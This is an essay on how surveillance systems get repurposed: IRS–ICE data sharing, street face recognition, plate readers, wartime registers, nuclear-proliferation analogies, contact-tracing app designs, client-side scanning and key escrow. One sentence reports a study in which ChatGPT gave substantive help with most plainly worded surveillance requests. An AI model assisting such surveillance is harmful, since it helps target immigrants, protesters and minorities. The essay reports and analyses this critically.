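ICE was supposed to supply each person's address so that the IRS could confirm it had the right taxpayer. Appeal judges quoted by Law&Crime said the IRS's automated check looked only for "any random five or nine digits" in the address field. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* reported the district judge's remark that ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address. According to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play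 in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*, she found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the tax code "approximately 42,695 times", which is about nine in ten of the addresses it disclosed.

The government had a real legal argument. In a separate case that month, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the exception authorises the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations in response to a valid request. The court also concluded that the law probably permits the kind of sharing the memorandum describes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. The IRS admitted that it had answered some incomplete requests but still asked the appeals court to lift the ban on sharing. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* (2026) reported the agency's argument that the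 taxpayer group behind the lawsuit had not shown that the agreement obstructed the group's core work.

On 8 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the ban on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the government's complaint that the ban hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The judges also warned that officials who wilfully and illegally disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences" (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*).

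In this route, a government ignores its own statute. Staff prevented this for months by refusing to cooperate, until officials could choose a different lawyer. The courts then stopped further transfers, but ICE already had the 47,289 addresses.

### Border photographs on the street

At airports, CBP compares travellers' faces with photographs the government already holds from passports, visas and earlier border crossings. It does this to confirm that travellers are the people named in their documents. In 2025 ICE agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which sends a picture taken on the street to CBP's matching service and returns a possible name and other personal details. The public learned of the app from leaked emails that June.

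Congress passed no law for this new use. Homeland Security, the parent department of both agencies, defended the app, Mobile Fortify, as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status. CBP's policy at airports is to let US citizens decline the face scan and to delete their photographs within 12 hours. By contrast, an internal Homeland Security document on Mobile Fortify stated that people could not refuse a scan and that the department would keep the photographs for 15 years, regardless of citizenship. Illinois and Chicago, which sued the department in January 2026, said the app had been used in the field more than 100,000 times.

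Hussain (2026) notes in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* that ICE had earlier used face recognition to search databases of driving-licence photographs. The street app saved ICE the cost of building a new collection. There is less evidence about the app than about plate readers or tax records, because in early 2026 the public had no log of individual searches to show how often the app was wrong or how many citizens agents had scanned.

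People who protest against ICE also worry that the agency is collecting data on them. ICE denies keeping a database of protesters, but its departing head told Congress in a letter that it collects data on people suspected of potentially unlawful activity (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). That category could include protesters.

### How AI makes old records more revealing

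A large archive gives people some protection because nobody has time to read it all. A clerk who spent one minute on each of the 1.28 million people in ICE's third request would need more than ten years of full-time work. Software removes that protection, and AI removes it for pictures and free text, which ordinary programs handle badly.

Officers can search Flock's photographs of cars by colour, bumper sticker, roof rack or broken window as well as by plate number. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, the software can reportedly also find vehicles that often appear near one another and list those that have visited a particular place. A town that bought cameras to find stolen cars could therefore look for every car with a certain campaign sticker, or for the cars that regularly park outside a certain mosque.

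Naarttijärvi would call this an increase in depth. A law that regulates only data collection may not apply, because nobody has collected anything new. If the police keep the original pictures, they can also run newer software on them, so the capability overhang grows until the pictures are deleted.

Joining two sets of records has a similar effect. A plate reader does not identify the driver, but according to *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos, 2026), immigration agents who notice a car can look up its plate in a state vehicle registry, get the owner's name and check it against their own databases within minutes. The plaintiffs in the tax case say that the IRS hired a contractor to build a single database of all its taxpayer information. The contractor originally helped customer-service staff find basic facts about callers. The plaintiffs see this and other changes as evidence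 of a broader data-sharing policy, which the IRS denies adopting.

Technical advice on surveillance is also easy to get. Hussain found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, though the prompts were not a representative sample.

AI's role in this repurposing is easy to exaggerate, because a government willing to act on crude results doesn't need a very capable model. The IRS transfer depended on a program that counted digits. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that a policing platform in Xinjiang, in western China, gathers data on the Uyghur minority with advanced computer vision but uses simple rules to decide whom to detain.

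### How representative are these cases?

Sania and colleagues compared how six AI systems developed from the first idea to their current state: Flock's cameras, British police vans with live facial recognition, an Amsterdam model for detecting welfare fraud, an Israeli system for identifying military targets in Gaza, the Xinjiang platform and a face-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as safeguards that staff can ignore and the use of administrative data for policing. The Moscow system is the clearest case of a changed purpose. The city introduced it so that passengers could pay with their faces, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

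The study cannot show how often this happens. The researchers chose systems partly for having enough public information in English, which probably favours controversial ones. They also looked for features that enable abuse and left features that might prevent it for later work. Even so, one of the six cases ended fairly reassuringly, with Amsterdam dismantling its welfare model after audits found bias.

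The American cases have a similar weakness. We know about them because a reporter, campaigner or judge had reason to look, and a camera network that only found stolen cars for ten years would not make the news. All three cases also involve immigration enforcement under one administration, so they are closer to a single test of several systems than to three independent tests. They show how easily a government can convert existing systems when it badly wants to find people, but not how often such a government comes to power.

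Nobody appears to have calculated a base rate of misuse for surveillance systems in general. Doing so would require a definition of misuse, a fixed period and a list of all comparable systems, including those that never caused a scandal. The list would have to either combine systems as different as pandemic contact-tracing apps and wartime population registers or be limited in advance to a narrower class.

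An appendix to the Washington state report lists 21 agencies with complete data for at least part of 2025. Of these, 18 (86%) had logs recording immigration-related searches. This is much better evidence than a collection of news stories, because the researchers also counted the agencies whose logs showed no such searches. But the appendix covers only one company in one state, and some agencies refused to release their logs.

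One search can reach thousands of networks, and the Yakima County searches alone appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies, so the 18 agencies were not 18 separate failures. The figure measures how exposed a connected camera is more than how often police departments choose to misuse one. The researchers suggest that the three remaining agencies escaped because they let only police in Washington search their networks. However, their table shows that one of the three had shared its network with organisations outside the state, and that agency's log covers only a month.

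Counts of searches are hard to interpret too. Denver's logs contain more than 1,400 immigration-related searches between June 2024 and April 2025, according to Colorado Newsline's *Frequent immigration-related searches of Denver Flock camera data revealed in logs*. Without the total number of searches, nobody can say whether that is a large share. The purpose of a search can also be unclear, since an officer who types "investigation" may be hiding an immigration search, and a Border Patrol agent may be looking for a drug smuggler. Misuse is also defined differently from state to state, so a search that Florida encourages may be illegal for an officer in Washington.

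A state auditor could produce a useful rate, at least for plate readers. The auditor would need to draw agencies at random, obtain every log for a fixed year and check a sample of searches against the case files. The Illinois audit of 12 agencies was a start, but it followed reports that Texas police had used Illinois cameras to look for a woman who had had an abortion, so the auditors already had good reason to expect problems.

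## Would a government set on abuse build the system anyway?

Even an accurate rate of misuse would not show how much of the misuse the infrastructure caused. A government that uses a camera network to find protesters might otherwise have found them through informers or through cameras bought for the purpose. If so, critics are blaming the network for something the government would have done anyway.

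The strongest form of the objection is that abuse happens when a government wants to abuse people and the courts, parliament and press are too weak to stop it. Such a government can build what it needs or buy it from a foreign supplier. A government that lacks the intent, or is checked by strong institutions, will mostly leave the spare capability unused. Refusing to build a useful system therefore gives up its benefits now and delays a future dictator by a year or two at most.

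Iraq is one example that supports this. It never had a nuclear power station. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired the technology to enrich uranium largely without other countries noticing, and it was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the Gulf War of 1990–91 ended the programme, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). In 1983 the CIA had found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. Its analysts were watching the civil route and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign country supplying a large reactor, but Iraq pursued enrichment instead.

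Stalin's government also seems to have had alternatives to the census. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how states have misused population data, reports that Soviet officials had used individual census records to pick out minorities for forced migration. By the 1937 census, though, the government apparently got names from other systems and used the census mainly to check how its policies were working.

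An existing capability may matter much more to governments that are only tempted to abuse it than to determined ones like these. The physicist John Holdren, whom Miller quotes, argued in 1983 that a civil nuclear programme might lead a country to build weapons in response to a provocation too slight to make it start from nothing. Volokh's imagined voters similarly approved face recognition only after the cameras were up.

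Existing infrastructure can make abuse easier even for a determined government. A government facing an election, a lawsuit or a war may not have a year or two to build a new system, and building one costs money, alerts the public and requires help from more people, who might refuse.

### Population registers in the Second World War

In 1938 the head of the Dutch statistics bureau, H. W. Methorst, wrote proudly of a new population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". It was meant to simplify municipal administration and support social research. Germany invaded in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. According to Seltzer and Anderson, these registers and the accompanying identity cards played an important part in finding people for deportation. They note that Dutch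 Jews had the highest death rate in occupied western Europe.

The historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, an essay for the Anne Frank House, compare the country with Belgium and France:

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share who did not survive | about 74% | about 38% | about 25% |
| Immigrants and refugees among them | about 15% | over 90% | about 50% |
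| Deported Jews arrested by local police | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |

The occupiers had lists of Jews in all three countries, so the gap can't simply be put down to the Dutch register. The authorities registered Jews in each country within months of the invasion, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, part of an online course from a European network of Holocaust archives. In July 1942 French police arrested almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region, using names and addresses from files that French officials had compiled in 1940 and 1941. In Belgium and the Netherlands the German police began by sending written orders to named individuals, and in both countries about half of those who received one ignored it. So the occupiers and their helpers could compile a usable list in a year or two, much as the objection predicts.

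Griffioen and Zeller explain the difference in deaths between the Netherlands and Belgium without reference to the register. In the Netherlands the German police ran the deportations almost alone and relied on deception. They issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, then withdrew them one by one. They left Jewish labour camps, hospitals and orphanages alone until many people thought them safe, then emptied them. When they emptied the labour camps in October 1942, they also rounded up the men's families, taking more than 12,000 people in all. In Belgium the police used violent round-ups, which quickly drove the remaining Jews into hiding. Many of them had fled persecution in eastern Europe and knew what to expect.

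In France the Germans depended on the French police. EHRI puts the German police there at about 7,400 men, compared with about 100,000 French policemen available for round-ups. In September 1942, after protests from church leaders and pressure from the United States, the Vichy government stopped large-scale arrests. The Germans still had the lists, but they had lost most of the people who carried out the arrests and could not fill any of the thirty trains set aside for October.

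A comparison within the Netherlands is better evidence about the register because it holds the occupation constant. Jewish refugees living there had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. But people who had already fled Germany were probably also quicker to hide and less trusting of official promises, so some of them might have survived even if they had registered.

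The register could have mattered even if it only saved the Germans some months. Networks for hiding people grew up in the Netherlands after the strikes of April and May 1943, and by then the Germans had already deported most of the country's Jews. If the deportations had started more slowly, more people would have had somewhere to hide. A comparison of three countries can't show how many more, because the countries differed in the type of occupation, the behaviour of the police and the chances of escape as well as in their records.

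### The American census and Japanese Americans

The effect on speed is clearer in the United States. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released its first tables on people of Japanese ancestry, from the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it supplied counts for each census tract, a small district of a city or county. It also supplied the military with maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. From late February it lent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help with the evacuation and internment.

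None of this required the bureau to release names. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", statistics for areas small enough for soldiers or police to act on. The law promised confidentiality for individual answers, so the bureau could comply with its wording and still tell the army which streets to search. The director was willing to go further and let defence authorities check individual records even before Congress took up a bill to set aside the confidentiality rule. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that the bureau had released names, but they later documented a disclosure from 1943.

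In the same months, the bureau's leaders backed a plan for a national population register for military and statistical use. The plan failed, even though the government was at war and had a strong motive and a frightened public behind it. The same government put the existing system to a new use in two days. This counts against the claim that governments simply build what they need. But the internment went ahead without the register, so a defender of that claim can reply that not having one protected nobody.

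The people who build a system may not be the ones who abuse it. In Rwanda in the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials used a population register to fix people's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, as part of a policy that favoured the Tutsi. The register was still running in April 1994, when the organisers of the genocide, whose main victims were Tutsi, used it to help plan the killing. Researchers have not yet worked out in detail how much the register contributed.

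The wartime cases give only modest support to the hope that staff will refuse. Seltzer and Anderson found that the statisticians who helped, or offered to, acted less often from ideology or fear than from career ambition and professional enthusiasm. Several saw a chance to build the data system they had always wanted. The writer Timandra Harkness describes an exception, an early computer expert who sabotaged the mechanised collection of data on Jews to save lives. Refusal can also bring only a brief delay. When ordinary Dutch police grew reluctant to make house-to-house arrests in 1942, the Germans replaced them within weeks with units of Dutch Nazis.

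Seltzer and Anderson argue that safeguards make misusing data more expensive or more politically damaging, and that an abuse carried out without the data will probably be less efficient and so kill fewer people. They do not claim that withholding data prevents atrocities. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register, and the register is now deliberately decentralised.

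### How much of the work does a civil enrichment plant do?

For nuclear technology, part of the saving can be calculated. Natural uranium contains 0.711% of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power stations contains around 4%, and a weapon typically uses about 90%. An enrichment plant splits its uranium into a richer product and a poorer remainder called tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using a "value function" of the fraction *x* of uranium-235:

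V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

If a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass T of tails, then

work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Because no uranium-235 disappears, the amount of feed follows from the three concentrations:

F = P × (product − tails) / (feed − tails)

Suppose a country wants 1 kg of uranium at 90% and makes it in two steps, stopping at fuel grade on the way. In the second step, the feed is at 4% and the tails come out at 0.711%, so the plant can put them back in with the natural uranium. This step needs (0.9 − 0.00711) / (0.04 − 0.00711), or 27.15 kg, of feed and leaves 26.15 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 at 90%, 2.924 at 4% and 4.869 at 0.711%, so the work is 1.758 + 26.15 × 4.869 − 27.15 × 2.924, or about 50 units.

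The first step must produce those 27.15 kg of uranium enriched to 4%. With tails at 0.3%, the plant must process 244.4 kg of natural uranium and discard 217.25 kg. The value function at 0.3% is 5.771, so the same formula gives about 143 separative work units for this step.

| Step | Uranium in | Product | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to 4% | 244.4 kg | 27.15 kg | 143 units |
| 4% to 90% | 27.15 kg | 1 kg | 50 units |

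So 143 of the 193 units, or 74%, go into reaching the 4% grade that a power station burns. The first step takes this much work, even though 4% is a long way from 90%, because most of the effort goes into removing the unwanted isotope, and this step discards nearly nine-tenths of the uranium. A plant that would need a year to do the whole job from natural uranium could do it in about three months from a stock of fuel-grade material.

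Only a country with both the material and a plant it can reconfigure gets the saving, and it would still have to design and build the weapon. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) are the technologies that can supply a bomb's core. International rules allow both for peaceful purposes under monitoring, but the United States has tried for decades to keep them even from its closest partners, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling them to any state that did not already have them, but the suppliers could not agree.

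### Does civil nuclear capability lead to weapons?

If spare capability tempts governments, countries with more civil nuclear technology should seek the bomb more often. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that they do, using data on more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced threats to their security. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk.

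A country that already wanted a bomb might sign more of these agreements, in which case the aid would reflect its intentions. In the later book *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann reports that the risk rises most when an international crisis follows the aid, which counts somewhat against this reading. In that pattern the capability came before the motive, and critics of surveillance systems worry about the same sequence.

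Nicholas Miller asked more narrowly whether countries with a nuclear energy programme, meaning a power reactor running or under construction, go on to seek nuclear weapons more often. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such a programme and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, ten had an energy programme at some point during the effort, but the energy programme came first in only five. Only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

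He then counted each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation. Countries with a reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme in 0.51% of their country-years, compared with 0.20% for other countries. This difference, which seems to support Fuhrmann, is based on only about four starts in 780 country-years and about eleven in 5,418. If only running reactors count, countries with one had the lower rate, 0.17% compared with 0.25%.

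Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without reactors. Miller therefore ran nine regressions using three measures of nuclear energy, adding controls for wealth and industry and then for politics and security. Seven of the nine estimates pointed to a lower risk of pursuing weapons, but none was statistically significant at the usual level. In a model that controlled for wealth and industry, the broadest measure of nuclear energy was associated with 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, and industrial capacity with odds about seven times as high. With so few cases, the data cannot rule out a moderate effect of nuclear energy, as Miller partly concedes, but a very large one would probably have shown up.

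Among countries that pursued a nuclear bomb, having a nuclear energy programme made little difference to their chances of success. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme succeeded (about 44%), as did three of the eight without one (about 38%). This result is fragile, since counting North Korea among the countries with an energy programme changes the rates to 50% and about 29%.

Miller argues that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier and politically harder to build. A power programme gives foreign intelligence agencies purchases, buildings and scientists to watch. Miller reviewed sixty declassified American assessments of countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. The analysts underestimated the weapons effort in 15% of cases where the country had an energy programme and in 52% where it did not. Their assessments of countries with energy programmes were hardly more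 accurate overall, because they overestimated those countries' efforts far more often. But overestimates may deter a weapons effort as well as accurate assessments do. Countries seeking weapons also faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had an energy programme, and in 9% if they did not.

Reactors also make a country dependent on other countries. Sweden designed its nuclear energy programme in the 1940s partly as the basis for a bomb. By the early 1960s it was relying on heavy water from the United States, and it then found that the cheapest reactors needed American enriched fuel, which came with inspections. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme. Most wanted to accept the demands, because they expected half the island's electricity to come from reactors whose fuel the Americans controlled.

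Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, so both may be right. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller suggests that the findings differ because training and research aid pass on knowledge without creating much that a foreign government can watch or cut off, while a power programme brings both knowledge and scrutiny. Neither study tests this directly.

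The nuclear studies imply that the money and time needed for conversion can fall a long way while the total conversion cost hardly changes, because the same infrastructure raises exposure and increases the number of outsiders whose cooperation a government needs. This is somewhat reassuring for people who want to build restricted systems, but it depends on someone keeping up the pressure. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all built bombs while running energy programmes, and in each case sanctions were absent, short-lived or ineffective. The studies also weaken the claim that determined governments need no help, because Fuhrmann found that training a few scientists changes the odds.

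### Why software and data are different

Nuclear power has outside inspectors and foreign suppliers who can cut off the fuel. A government searching its own tax records has neither, and it may control the officials who are supposed to audit the searches. Miller's offsetting costs are therefore likely to be much smaller for a domestic database, and his reassuring result should not be applied to one. The costs may be larger where a foreign company runs the system, can see how customers use it, and is willing to withdraw service.

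Even with a full stock of reactor fuel, a country must still do about 50 units of enrichment work for every kilogram of weapons material, and the second kilogram takes as much work as the first. By contrast, adding a name to a watchlist takes almost no effort, even when repeated a thousand times. Data is also easy to copy, so a court that stops one agency from sending data to another may not be able to recover what was already sent, as happened with the addresses that ICE received from the IRS.

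The objection is strongest for software. A government that wants face-matching or search tools can usually buy them in months, so refusing to develop them for a restricted use delays it very little. Data about people are harder to replace, because the quality of a register depends on the trust of the people who fill it in. Before the war, the Dutch had no reason to lie when they gave their details to municipal clerks, but the refugees who had learned to distrust officials stayed off the later lists. A government that waits until people fear it can still order a registration, as the French authorities did in 1940 and 1941, but the people it most wants to find have a reason to stay away.

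## Can a system be engineered to do only the permitted job?

If personal data is the part of a surveillance system that a government can't easily replace, a system that never gathers the data should leave little to convert to other uses. The COVID-19 pandemic tested this idea. In 2020 many governments wanted a phone app that would warn people who had spent time near someone infectious, and engineers offered two main designs. Singapore chose one that gave officials a readable list of an infected person's contacts. Apple and Google built the other, which compares records on each person's own phone.

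### Two designs for contact tracing

In both designs, phones use Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to broadcast an ID that changes every few minutes. Each phone stores the IDs it receives from nearby phones.

Singapore's app, TraceTogether, used a protocol called BlueTrace. Ahmed, Michelin and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, describe its steps:

1. The user registers a mobile number with a central server. The server issues temporary IDs, each valid for about 15 minutes, and encrypts them with a key that only the server's operator holds.
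2. Phones that come close to each other swap IDs and store them with the time and signal strength.
3. When a user tests positive, a health official arranges for the phone to upload its stored list.
4. The server decrypts each ID on the list, finds the mobile number it belongs to and estimates how close the two people were and for how long. Officials then contact those at risk.

The Apple–Google system, called exposure notification, works differently, as Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) explains:

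1. Each phone generates a random key every day and keeps it.
2. From that key the phone computes a new ID for every ten-minute interval, or 144 a day. Phones nearby store the IDs they receive.
3. A user who tests positive can agree to upload the phone's keys for the last 14 days.
4. The server sends those keys to every participating phone. Each phone recomputes the 2,016 IDs that the infected person's phone could have broadcast, compares them with the IDs it has stored, and alerts its owner if it finds a risky match.

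TraceTogether and exposure notification differ mainly in what an infected person uploads. A TraceTogether user uploaded the IDs of everyone nearby, and the server could turn each one into a phone number. With exposure notification, the user uploads only the keys to their own phone's broadcasts, so the server never receives a record of a meeting. In *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) proposed a very similar design and argued that nobody could compel the release of data such a server didn't hold. They warned that a central server like Singapore's could reconstruct who had met whom. Anyone with that server's key could also identify people from IDs collected by a Bluetooth receiver in the street.

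The phone-based design still leaves some overhang. Police who extracted the data from two suspects' phones could in principle recompute one phone's IDs and look for them on the other. Once an infected person's keys are public, someone with enough Bluetooth receivers could also trace that person's movements through a day. But both methods require separate work for each person, and neither produces a searchable record of the whole population.

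### What happened to Singapore's promise

TraceTogether's website used to promise that "data will only be used for COVID-19 contact tracing", according to Engadget's *Singapore police can access data from the country's contract tracing app*. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said there was no intention to use the app to catch people breaking existing rules, as CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* reports.

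On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data. Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." Ministers acknowledged that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation.

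The police did not need new technology, because the server could already decode the encrypted IDs on a seized phone for contact tracers. The revised privacy policy said officers could ask users to upload their data. With exposure notification, a police order would have produced a list of random-looking numbers that no central key could decode.

In February the government introduced the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), which took effect on 1 March. It restricted police access to seven categories of serious crime:

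- unlawful use or possession of explosives, corrosive substances, firearms or dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody where the person is likely to harm others imminently
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

An official who used the data for anything else faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both. Ministers could not extend the list of crimes without going back to Parliament.

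The UN's special rapporteur on privacy cited the programme as an example of "surveillance creep". In *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur* (2021), Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected both that description and the term "function creep", arguing that the police already had a general power to demand data and that the new law had narrowed it. This is correct about the law, but people had joined after hearing that the data was for contact tracing only, and compared with that promise the purpose had widened. The police had been able to demand the data from the start, and the government had either overlooked this or failed to mention it.

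It is hard to tell how much trust the government lost. Tarabay (2021), in *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data*, reported an unusually fierce public argument. A Singaporean lawyer said many people had written in to say they might switch their device on only when they needed it. Participation still rose from 78% of residents in early January to more than 80% by 1 February, according to the digital ministry's statement, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (MDDI, 2021). That figure counts everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a Bluetooth token, whether or not they kept it on. The government also planned to make the system compulsory for entering workplaces and schools.

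Singapore had dismantled the system by 1 February 2024, deleting the contact-tracing data and taking down the servers, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police will keep only the data from the murder case, indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction. So infrastructure doesn't always outlast its safeguards, although this system had an obvious end date and few people had a reason to keep it running.

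### What health authorities gave up

Exposure notification tells users that they were near an infected person in the past 14 days, but not who or where. Seto, Challa and Ware (2021) point out in *Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* that users therefore can't tell, for example, whether they were wearing a mask at the time. Health authorities could not use the app to find where the virus was spreading or which groups were most exposed. Many authorities didn't know how many people had been alerted or had taken a test because of an alert, which made it hard to show that the app worked.

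Troncoso and colleagues had left some of these functions out on purpose. Their design does not locate hotspots or check whether infected people stay at home, because either would have required much more data. Restricting the system therefore meant having it do less. A government that considers hotspot detection essential would say that the two designs do different tasks.

The reduced job was still worth doing. England and Wales used the Apple–Google system, and *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* estimates that the app's alerts prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in the first year. The plausible range for deaths is wide, from 4,600 to 13,000, mainly because researchers had to estimate how much people changed their behaviour after an alert. Singapore reported that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average contact-tracing time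 from four days to less than a day and a half. These results measure different things, so they can't show which design saved more lives.

### Scanning on the device

Keeping the processing on the phone does not by itself limit what a system can be used for. Client-side scanning also runs on the phone, and its critics regard it as one of the most dangerous kinds of surveillance infrastructure. Unlike an exposure alert, which goes to the phone's owner, a scanner reports the owner to someone else.

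Apple announced the best-known plan in August 2021. When a user uploaded a photo to iCloud, Apple's storage service, the iPhone would compare the picture's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from known child abuse images. Apple would encrypt the list so that users could not read it. The phone would attach an encrypted "voucher" to each upload but could not determine whether the picture had matched. Apple could open the vouchers for matching pictures only when an account had about 30 matches, and an employee would then check the pictures before reporting the user.

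The program only checks whether two strings of bits match, so a new list would have been enough to change its target, as with other fingerprint scanners. *Bugs in our Pockets* makes this its main objection and also argues that offenders could evade the scanner, so the public would take on the risk for an uncertain benefit.

Supporters reply that scanning on the phone is more private than the usual alternative of a company inspecting every picture on its servers. Apple also planned to include a fingerprint only if child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it, and promised to refuse government requests to add other material. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote in 2022 that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be done safely in many situations. They were writing about child protection,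 where doing nothing harms children whose abusers share pictures over encrypted services.

Apple's rules would have made the system harder to convert to other uses. A government that wanted to find owners of a banned poster would have needed help from two organisations and Apple's reviewers, or an order forcing Apple to change the design. But these obstacles all depended on people continuing to refuse. Users could not inspect the list, and publishing the original images to prove what was on it would have been illegal and cruel. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from iPhones and produced unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple paused the plan that September and abandoned it in December 2022.

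The European Union has been arguing about similar scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law, often called Chat Control, that could have covered encrypted messages. Laas writes in *Chat control as the foundation of a surveillance society* that under an autumn 2025 version, users would have had to accept scanning of their attachments or lose the ability to send pictures, videos and links. Laas argues that people are safe from a future authoritarian government only if the capability is absent, whatever the law says about its use. In November 2025 the member states dropped the explicit obligation to scan, but critics quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) thought the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

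*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the law. If that holds, the law will not require scanners on phones. An interim regulation lets companies scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028, and the remaining dispute is about permanent rules for that scanning. Parliament insists on specific targets and a judge's approval, but the member states and the Commission disagree, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next talks are scheduled for 8 December. Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass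 Scanning mandate* (2026).

### Key escrow

Governments have also tried to keep access to encrypted messages through key escrow, in which a company or agency holds a copy of each user's decryption key and releases it only under legal authority. The American government proposed this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a warrant would collect both halves.

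During a call, the chip sent an extra block of data that let the police identify the chip and recover the key for that call. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with the block. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values. The user could then encrypt the call without letting the police recover the key, so the government could not make people use its spare-key system as intended.

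*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by 15 security experts, many of whom later wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, makes three technical objections to such schemes. First, modern messaging apps delete each key soon after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last month's messages, but escrow requires someone to keep a way of recovering those keys. Second, escrow makes systems more complex, and complex systems have more flaws. Third, whoever stores the keys becomes a target, since one theft could open millions of people's messages. The paper adds that dozens of governments would want access to an app sold worldwide, and no one has explained which of them should get it.

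Defenders of escrow answer the point about theft by noting that phone makers already guard a few extremely valuable keys, which they use to sign software updates. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed in 2018 that they guard escrow keys in the same way. Police would need physical possession of the phone, and unlocking it would permanently freeze it, so the owner would find out and mass surveillance would be slow and conspicuous. This is a better design than a database of everyone's keys. However, a company signs updates fairly rarely, while police around the world might submit thousands of unlocking requests a week, so more staff would handle the keys and a forged request would be harder to spot. Intruders have gained access to telephone interception systems in spite of warrants, which is some reason to take that risk seriously.

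### Which limits would survive an update?

Most proposals for limiting a system's purpose combine a few general techniques. These techniques block different routes to misuse, and a software update would weaken each differently.

| Technique | Misuse it blocks | What a later update could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Local processing | Insider searches and theft from a central server | Devices could start sending their stored data to the server |
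| Data deletion | All four routes, for data that is already gone | The system could keep new data for longer, but could not restore old data |
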